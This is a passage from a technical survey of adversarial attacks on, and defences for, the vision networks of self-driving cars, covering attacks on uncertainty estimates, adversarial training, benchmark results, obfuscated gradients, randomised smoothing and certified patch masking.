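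In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that a Bayesian network was significantly more robust to adversarial examples, but they generated those examples using an ordinary network. The result therefore shows how well adversarial examples transfer between networks, and an attacker who knows that the target is Bayesian can create more effective ones. The transfer result may be relevant to a car whose software is secret, since the attackers of the four commercial cars also had to rely on public networks.

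### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may want to change the uncertainty estimate instead of the label. Lowering the uncertainty of a wrong prediction keeps the system from flagging it, as in the experiments by Grosse and colleagues. A car that relied on an uncertainty threshold would accept the false "no passing" sign and continue at its normal speed, without consulting another sensor or a larger model. If the developers choose images for labelling by their uncertainty, they would probably skip this one, so the next version of the network would not learn from it and could repeat the error.

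An attack that raises the uncertainty of a correct prediction causes a false alarm. The car might slow down, hand over to its driver or stop, even though it has read a sign correctly. A pattern beside the road could do this to every passing car with the same software. Developers could raise the uncertainty threshold for an alarm, but the car would then miss more genuine corner cases.

A false alarm may be easier to cause in an ensemble than a hidden error. Suppose all five sign readers correctly give "no passing" a score of 0.01, and an attack raises the score of just one of them to 0.99. The average is 0.21, so the ensemble still returns "30 km/h", but the mutual information rises to 0.65 bits and exceeds the threshold of 0.5. A hidden error requires nearly all the readers to agree on the wrong label. Adding networks can therefore make hidden errors harder to cause, but it also gives an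 attacker who wants a false alarm more networks to choose from.

Grosse and colleagues incidentally observed a related effect when their Bayesian network gave uncertain predictions for some altered inputs that it still labelled correctly. An alteration can therefore lower confidence without causing an error, but the study did not measure how reliably an attacker could produce that result.

An attacker can cause wrong labels by changing inputs to raise the model's uncertainty. *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) used the spread of MC dropout predictions to guide an attack. It reports that this worked about as well as raising the loss, and that combining both goals worked better, raising the success rate from 82.6% to 85.4% on MNIST, from 82.9% to 89.9% on Fashion-MNIST and from 88.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10.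 Raising uncertainty often moves an input to the boundary between two classes, where a small further change is enough to alter the label.

Dia and colleagues used uncertainty differently, to choose which parts of an image to alter. Against the Bayesian classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard attack changed 99% of the values in an image. Their version changed 63% and still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. In both studies, the attack used a signal that developers might install as a warning.

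### From small classifiers to road scenes

The image experiments in this section all tested classifiers, mostly on handwritten digits, clothing or 32-by-32-pixel photographs, so they do not directly show how well uncertainty would reveal attacks on object detectors or segmentation networks. A physical attack could be easier to detect because it usually needs a large, visible pattern, which may be unlike the network's training data. But in principle, an attacker could also optimise the pattern to keep the network's uncertainty low.

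A detector has no uncertainty estimate for an object it misses, so an attack that removes every box around a pedestrian also avoids triggering an alarm based on uncertainty. The attacker doesn't need to make the networks output the same wrong label, because the alarm receives no boxes from either a hidden person or an empty part of the scene.

Disagreement between passes can help the attacker. GroupEnsemble, for example, lowers its confidence in an object that some passes miss. If an attack hides a pedestrian in three of five passes and the highest remaining confidence is 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A car that discarded every box below 0.5 would lose the pedestrian, although two passes had found them. To avoid this, the car would have to keep such boxes and treat the disagreement as a warning, but it would then also respond to more false detections.

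In segmentation, every pixel has an uncertainty value, so an attack cannot remove the estimate. But if all the networks in an ensemble confidently label a pedestrian's pixels "road", the uncertainty map looks the same as it does for an empty street.

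## How networks are made more robust to adversarial inputs

An attacker who can keep a network's uncertainty low can avoid any alarm based on it, so most defences try to make the network label altered inputs correctly. The most successful method so far is to train the network on adversarial examples. Certified methods prove that no change within a given range can alter the prediction, but that range is narrow.

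### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation over a maximisation:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

The inner maximisation is the problem the attacker solves, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. E is the average over training pairs.

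*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used a budget of 8 intensity levels out of 255 for small photographs, with ten attack steps of 2 levels each. Suppose the developers of the sign reader do the same with a training picture of a 30 km/h sign. The algorithm first adds a random change within the budget. It then takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, which might lower the score for "30 km/h" from 0.95 to 0.40 and raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.92. Finally, it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, keeping "30 km/h" as the correct label. When the same picture comes up again, the algorithm has to compute a new change, because the old one was made for the old parameters.

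Each step of adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Developers could avoid most of the extra computation by generating the altered pictures in advance on a similar network. But Mądry and colleagues point out that training on these pictures does not protect against an attacker who knows the final network's parameters.

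Another way to save computation is to take fewer attack steps. *Generalist++* (2025) uses three instead of ten on ImageNet. *SORA* (2026) uses a single step and outperforms other single-step methods, but its results are still modest. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, its network correctly labelled 57.26% of unaltered images and 18.56% of attacked ones.

### Results on a public benchmark

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. It lists each network's clean accuracy (the share of unaltered images it labels correctly) and robust accuracy (the share it still labels correctly under attack). In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each category. The last column gives the average loss of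 clean accuracy across all networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
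| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

Attacks limited by Euclidean distance are the easiest to resist because their limit is much smaller. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit of 0.5.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above the 44.04% that RobustBench recorded for the network by Mądry and colleagues. An ordinary network in the same list had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The newest network in Bunzel's audit dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best recent work. It also lacks a strong result from that year, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), who report 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet. They reduced the computation needed by using only two or three attack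 steps and by showing the network most of its 5.12 billion training samples at 84 by 84 pixels, about a seventh of the area of a standard 224 by 224 image.

All four networks in the table use *MeanSparse* (2024), a modification that developers add after adversarial training. It removes small variations of each internal feature around its mean. If a feature has a mean of 2.0 and the modification removes variations of up to 0.1 in either direction, an attack that moves the feature from 2.0 to 2.08 has no effect on later layers.

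A ranking at one budget can be misleading because the order may change at another. For example, network A might keep 70% of its labels at a budget of 8 levels and 10% at 16, while network B keeps 65% and 30%. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that such reversals are common. When they varied the budget, 17 networks on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places under the Euclidean norm, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under the maximum norm. They propose ranking networks by their accuracy over the whole range of budgets.

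### Why clean accuracy falls

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, including ones that help on normal images. In the earlier example, relying on the faint texture would raise the loss during adversarial training, because an attack can make the texture indicate the wrong class. The network therefore learns to give it little weight and loses that information on normal images too.

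The loss of accuracy is smaller in recent networks. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Larger networks probably account for some of this. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that ordinary training still gave the most accurate networks, but that larger networks lost less accuracy under adversarial training. It suggests that even larger networks might lose none.

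Adversarial training with a very small budget can even raise clean accuracy. In *RobustART* (2021), it did so on ImageNet for transformers and MLP-Mixers, another type of image network, but lowered clean accuracy for convolutional networks. The budget was half an intensity level in the paper's experiments on one transformer. Training with a budget that small would not protect against the attacks on the leaderboard, which can change each value by eight times as much on ImageNet.

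### How far data and computing power go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images to predict how robustness would grow. With perfect training images, their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. The fitted formula suggests that developers should increase both at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, the best network would have about three times as many parameters and see about 3.3 times as many images.

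Following this advice, they reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, about three points above the previous record. But they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training.

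The predicted limit may be partly due to the test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misread, and classed 727 as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different kind of animal. By the definition used here, these are not adversarial examples, since a person would misread them too. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

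They estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all the attacked images, close to the predicted limit. This assumes that people would make no errors on the 7,371 images the network got right. The three people also belonged to the research team, so the close match only weakly supports the prediction.

### Robust detectors and segmentation networks

A detector's training loss adds up errors in the class and errors in the box, and an attack can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose that raising a pixel value by one level would raise the class loss by 0.3 and lower the box loss by 0.4. An attack on the total loss would lower the pixel value, which makes the class easier to recognise. A network trained only against such attacks may be vulnerable to an attacker who only wants to change "person" to "pole". Developers could compute separate attacks on the class and the box and train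 on whichever does more damage, but this would roughly double the computation needed to find the attacks.

A detector's robustness also depends on its backbone, the network from which its training normally starts, which has already learned to turn images into features by classifying photographs. If a small change to the image greatly changes these features, the later layers receive misleading information about both the class and the box. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that starting from an adversarially trained backbone was essential for robustness. After a short period of further adversarial training, their detectors were significantly more robust than earlier ones, with no change in structure. They also concluded that earlier work on robust detectors had given a false sense of security.

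Robust backbones also help in segmentation. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) starts from a robust ImageNet classifier because adversarial training is much harder for segmentation than for classification. It also introduces a stronger test that combines three attacks, two targeting the share of correctly labelled pixels and one targeting the mean IoU.

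Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) attacked ordinary and robustly trained networks using several losses. The table shows the accuracy of the smaller networks in two tests, with the losses labelled by the paper's own abbreviations.

| Loss used by the attack | Ordinary, test 1 | Robust, test 1 | Ordinary, test 2 | Robust, test 2 |
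|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | 15.73% | 92.37% | 15.34% | 83.69% |
| MCE | 3.04% | 91.95% | 1.93% | 82.87% |
| MSL | 0.03% | 74.03% | 0.12% | 59.35% |
| BCE | 0.01% | 74.12% | 0.02% | 59.66% |

Robust training helps greatly in every row, but an evaluation using only the JSD attack would overstate the robust network's accuracy by 18 to 24 points. Even with 74% accuracy, a network could miss every pedestrian in a street image.

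### Defences that hid the gradient

Many defences looked strong because they made adversarial examples harder to find, not because they removed them. Suppose the sign reader rounds every pixel value to the nearest 10 before processing it. A tiny change to a value of 104 has no effect because it still rounds to 100. The gradient is therefore zero, and a gradient attack fails. But if the attacker raises the value by 2, to 106, it rounds to 110, so the defence turns a change of 2 into a change of 10. The attacker can find which values to raise by computing the gradient for the same network without the rounding step.

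The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which defences obscure gradients. Some, like the rounding step, make the gradient missing or wrong. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs each time. Others pass the input through a network many times, which can make the gradient extremely large or small. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences examined from a leading machine-learning conference relied on obscured gradients. For randomised defences, it averaged the gradient over many runs, much as designers of printed patches average over many views.

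Stronger tests showed that many other defences were less robust than claimed. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 defences that involve no randomness. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for eight the difference was more than 30 percentage points.

AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses. A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network, using a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, replaced this rule with a simple average, attacked that version and used the altered images against the original defence.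 The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack, with a budget of 8 levels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With transfer from the simplified version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

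The test used only 100 images per dataset, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance. Attackers also make mistakes. In an earlier version of the evaluation, a programming error allowed changes ten times too large, and one of the defence's designers found it.

Developers can look for signs of obscured gradients, but passing this check proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that five commonly used signs do not cover every case. Zhang and colleagues recommend attacks designed for the specific defence. This advice may also matter for the top of the leaderboard, because *MeanSparse*, much like rounding, makes the network flat in places. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, which reduces the risk of overestimating robustness, but an attack transferred from the same network without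 *MeanSparse* would be a useful additional check.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a provable guarantee that holds however skilled the attacker is. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes the basic procedure. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. It then computes a radius within which no change to the original image can alter that label.

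*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the formula for the radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_a is the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and p_b is the probability that it receives the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33.

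Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the sign reader labels 99% of the noisy copies "30 km/h" and 1% "no passing". The radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16 in the Euclidean norm. This matches the earlier calculation with noisy photographs, which assumed an error region with a flat edge, which the proof shows is the worst case.

A change of 2 intensity levels to every value in a 48 by 48 pixel image of a sign has a Euclidean norm of about 0.65 on this scale, so the proof covers it. A change of 8 levels has a norm of about 2.6, which is outside the proof's radius.

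The system can't measure the two probabilities exactly, so it estimates them cautiously from a limited number of copies. Even if all of 1,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_a at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With a camera running at 10 frames a second, using 1,000 copies per frame would take 10,000 classifications a second for one sign.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this radius is the best possible for Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, meaning that for 49% of the test images, the label was correct and no change within that radius could alter it. Spread evenly over all the values in a 224 by 224 pixel image, a change of this size would alter each value by only about a third of an intensity level.

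Patches are far outside this range. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values. If each changes by 0.5, the norm is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the radius in the example. A radius of 1.16 allows a change of 0.5 in only five values, and two colour pixels contain six. To certify the whole patch with the same probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would completely obscure any sign in the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes, but certifying against patches requires a method that limits how many pixels change rather than how much they change.

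### Certified masking against patches

If a mask covers the patch completely, the patch's colours no longer matter. Because the patch's location is unknown, the system tries masks in many places. For an image of 48 by 48 pixels, 25 overlapping masks of 16 by 16 pixels are enough to ensure that at least one completely covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, wherever the patch is.

The developers first test the classifier on an unaltered, labelled sign with each mask alone and each pair of masks, which takes 325 classifications. If all of them are correct, the following procedure will correctly label the sign with any 8 by 8 patch on it.

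The system classifies the attacked sign under each of the 25 masks. If all the labels agree, it returns that label, which must be correct because one of the masks hides the patch. If they disagree, the system takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every possible second mask in turn. It returns a minority label that stays the same under every second mask, or the majority label if there is none. A wrong label cannot pass this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes because the first mask already hides the patch.

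The proof fails if the masks hide something the classifier needs. For example, two masks could cover the 3 in "30". Larger patches require larger masks, so fewer signs pass the test.

Researchers have certified object detectors mainly against patches that hide objects. *DetectorGuard* (2021) raises an alert when a patch appears to have hidden an object. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs the detector on many partly masked copies of the image. An attacker fails to hide a pedestrian if one mask removes the patch and the detector still finds part of the pedestrian in the rest of the image.

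*DetectorGuard* measures success by certified recall, the share of all real objects that provably no patch within the assumed limits can hide. This depends on clean recall, the share of objects the detector finds without an attack. If a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians and the proof succeeds for 30 of them, clean recall is 80% and certified recall is 30%. The other 50 detected pedestrians may or may not be safe from an actual attack. In *ObjectSeeker*'s tests, certified recall rose with clean recall and the gap between them stayed about the same, so a better detector should give better guarantees.

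A patch on a pedestrian's coat is harder to defend against than one on a nearby wall, because masking the coat also hides much of the pedestrian. *ObjectSeeker* normally counts an object as found even if the detector's box covers only a small part of it. A box around a pedestrian's feet could be enough to make a car brake, but would be a poor basis for predicting the pedestrian's path. Masking also creates extra boxes, and the threshold for keeping them strongly affects the number of false detections and the certified recall.

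These guarantees do not cover a patch that makes a car detect an object that isn't there. They also apply to one image at a time. This may be an advantage when an attack hides a sign, since a car that stores the signs it has detected only needs the attack to fail in one frame.

### Fog, noise and unknown objects

Adversarial training is most likely to help with natural changes that resemble the attacks used in training. Camera noise changes many pixel values by small amounts, so a network that has learned to ignore adversarial changes of that size should also tolerate noise. *RobustART* provides some evidence for a wider benefit. It tests networks on corrupted images, difficult natural photographs and unfamiliar classes as well as on attacks, and concludes that adversarial training improves the overall robustness of transformers and MLP-Mixers. But it also suggests that adversarial examples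 can be too difficult to learn when training already includes many other kinds of altered image.

The evidence is less favourable for convolutional networks, which are still common in driving research. They lost accuracy on clean images in *RobustART*, as did most networks in Bunzel's comparison. A network that makes more mistakes on clean images may also make more on unusual ones, even if its accuracy falls less when conditions get worse.

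Fog could be a particular problem because it makes large, smooth changes that ordinary adversarial training does not include. Suppose fog lets through 70% of the light from a sign and replaces the other 30% with grey light that has a value of 200. A dark pixel with a value of 50 then becomes 95. This change of 45 levels is more than five times a perturbation budget of 8 levels.

Fog reduces contrast. If the number on a sign has a pixel value of 20 and its background has a value of 220, very dense fog that lets through 8% of the light reduces the difference from 200 levels to 16. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels could erase this difference by lightening the number and darkening the background. Adversarial training may therefore teach the network not to rely on contrasts this faint, even though dense fog leaves only faint ones. Developers would have to test for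 this on foggy images, and they can add simulated fog to the training data if they find this effect.

Network size can confuse comparisons between robust and ordinary networks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured the average failure rate of many networks on random changes, masked images and natural corruptions. The rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, largely regardless of how the networks were trained. A large robust network may therefore handle fog better than a small ordinary one because it is larger. These tests did not search for the worst possible change, so they do not show that larger networks resist adversarial attacks.

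Adversarial training does not solve the basic problem with unknown objects. The network still has no class for the ice warning, and the altered training pictures all show known signs. Salvatore and colleagues found that more robust networks gave high scores to a narrower range of meaningless images, which may help with some unfamiliar inputs. But an ice warning has real edges, colours and symbols, and can share robust features with a known sign.

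### Confidence after adversarial training

Adversarial training probably makes softmax scores more cautious, but not better for every purpose. Training on attacked images favours scores that match the accuracy on those images. Because accuracy is lower under attack, a network can be well calibrated on both normal and attacked images only if its confidence falls too. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison labels 93.6% of normal images correctly but only 75.28% of attacked ones. If its average confidence were 0.84 on both, it would be underconfident by about 10 points on normal images and overconfident by about 9 points under attack. Temperature scaling could raise its confidence to match its accuracy on normal images, but this would worsen the overconfidence under attack.

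Lower scores are also not an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because the network may lack knowledge or may merely have learned to expect attacks. Adversarial training may help methods based on feature distances by limiting how far a small change to the image can move its features, which corresponds to the upper limit K_U in the earlier condition on distances. It does not enforce the lower limit K_L, so feature collapse can still occur. The developers of a robust sign reader would therefore still have to test its uncertainty estimates separately on normal, unfamiliar and attacked signs.
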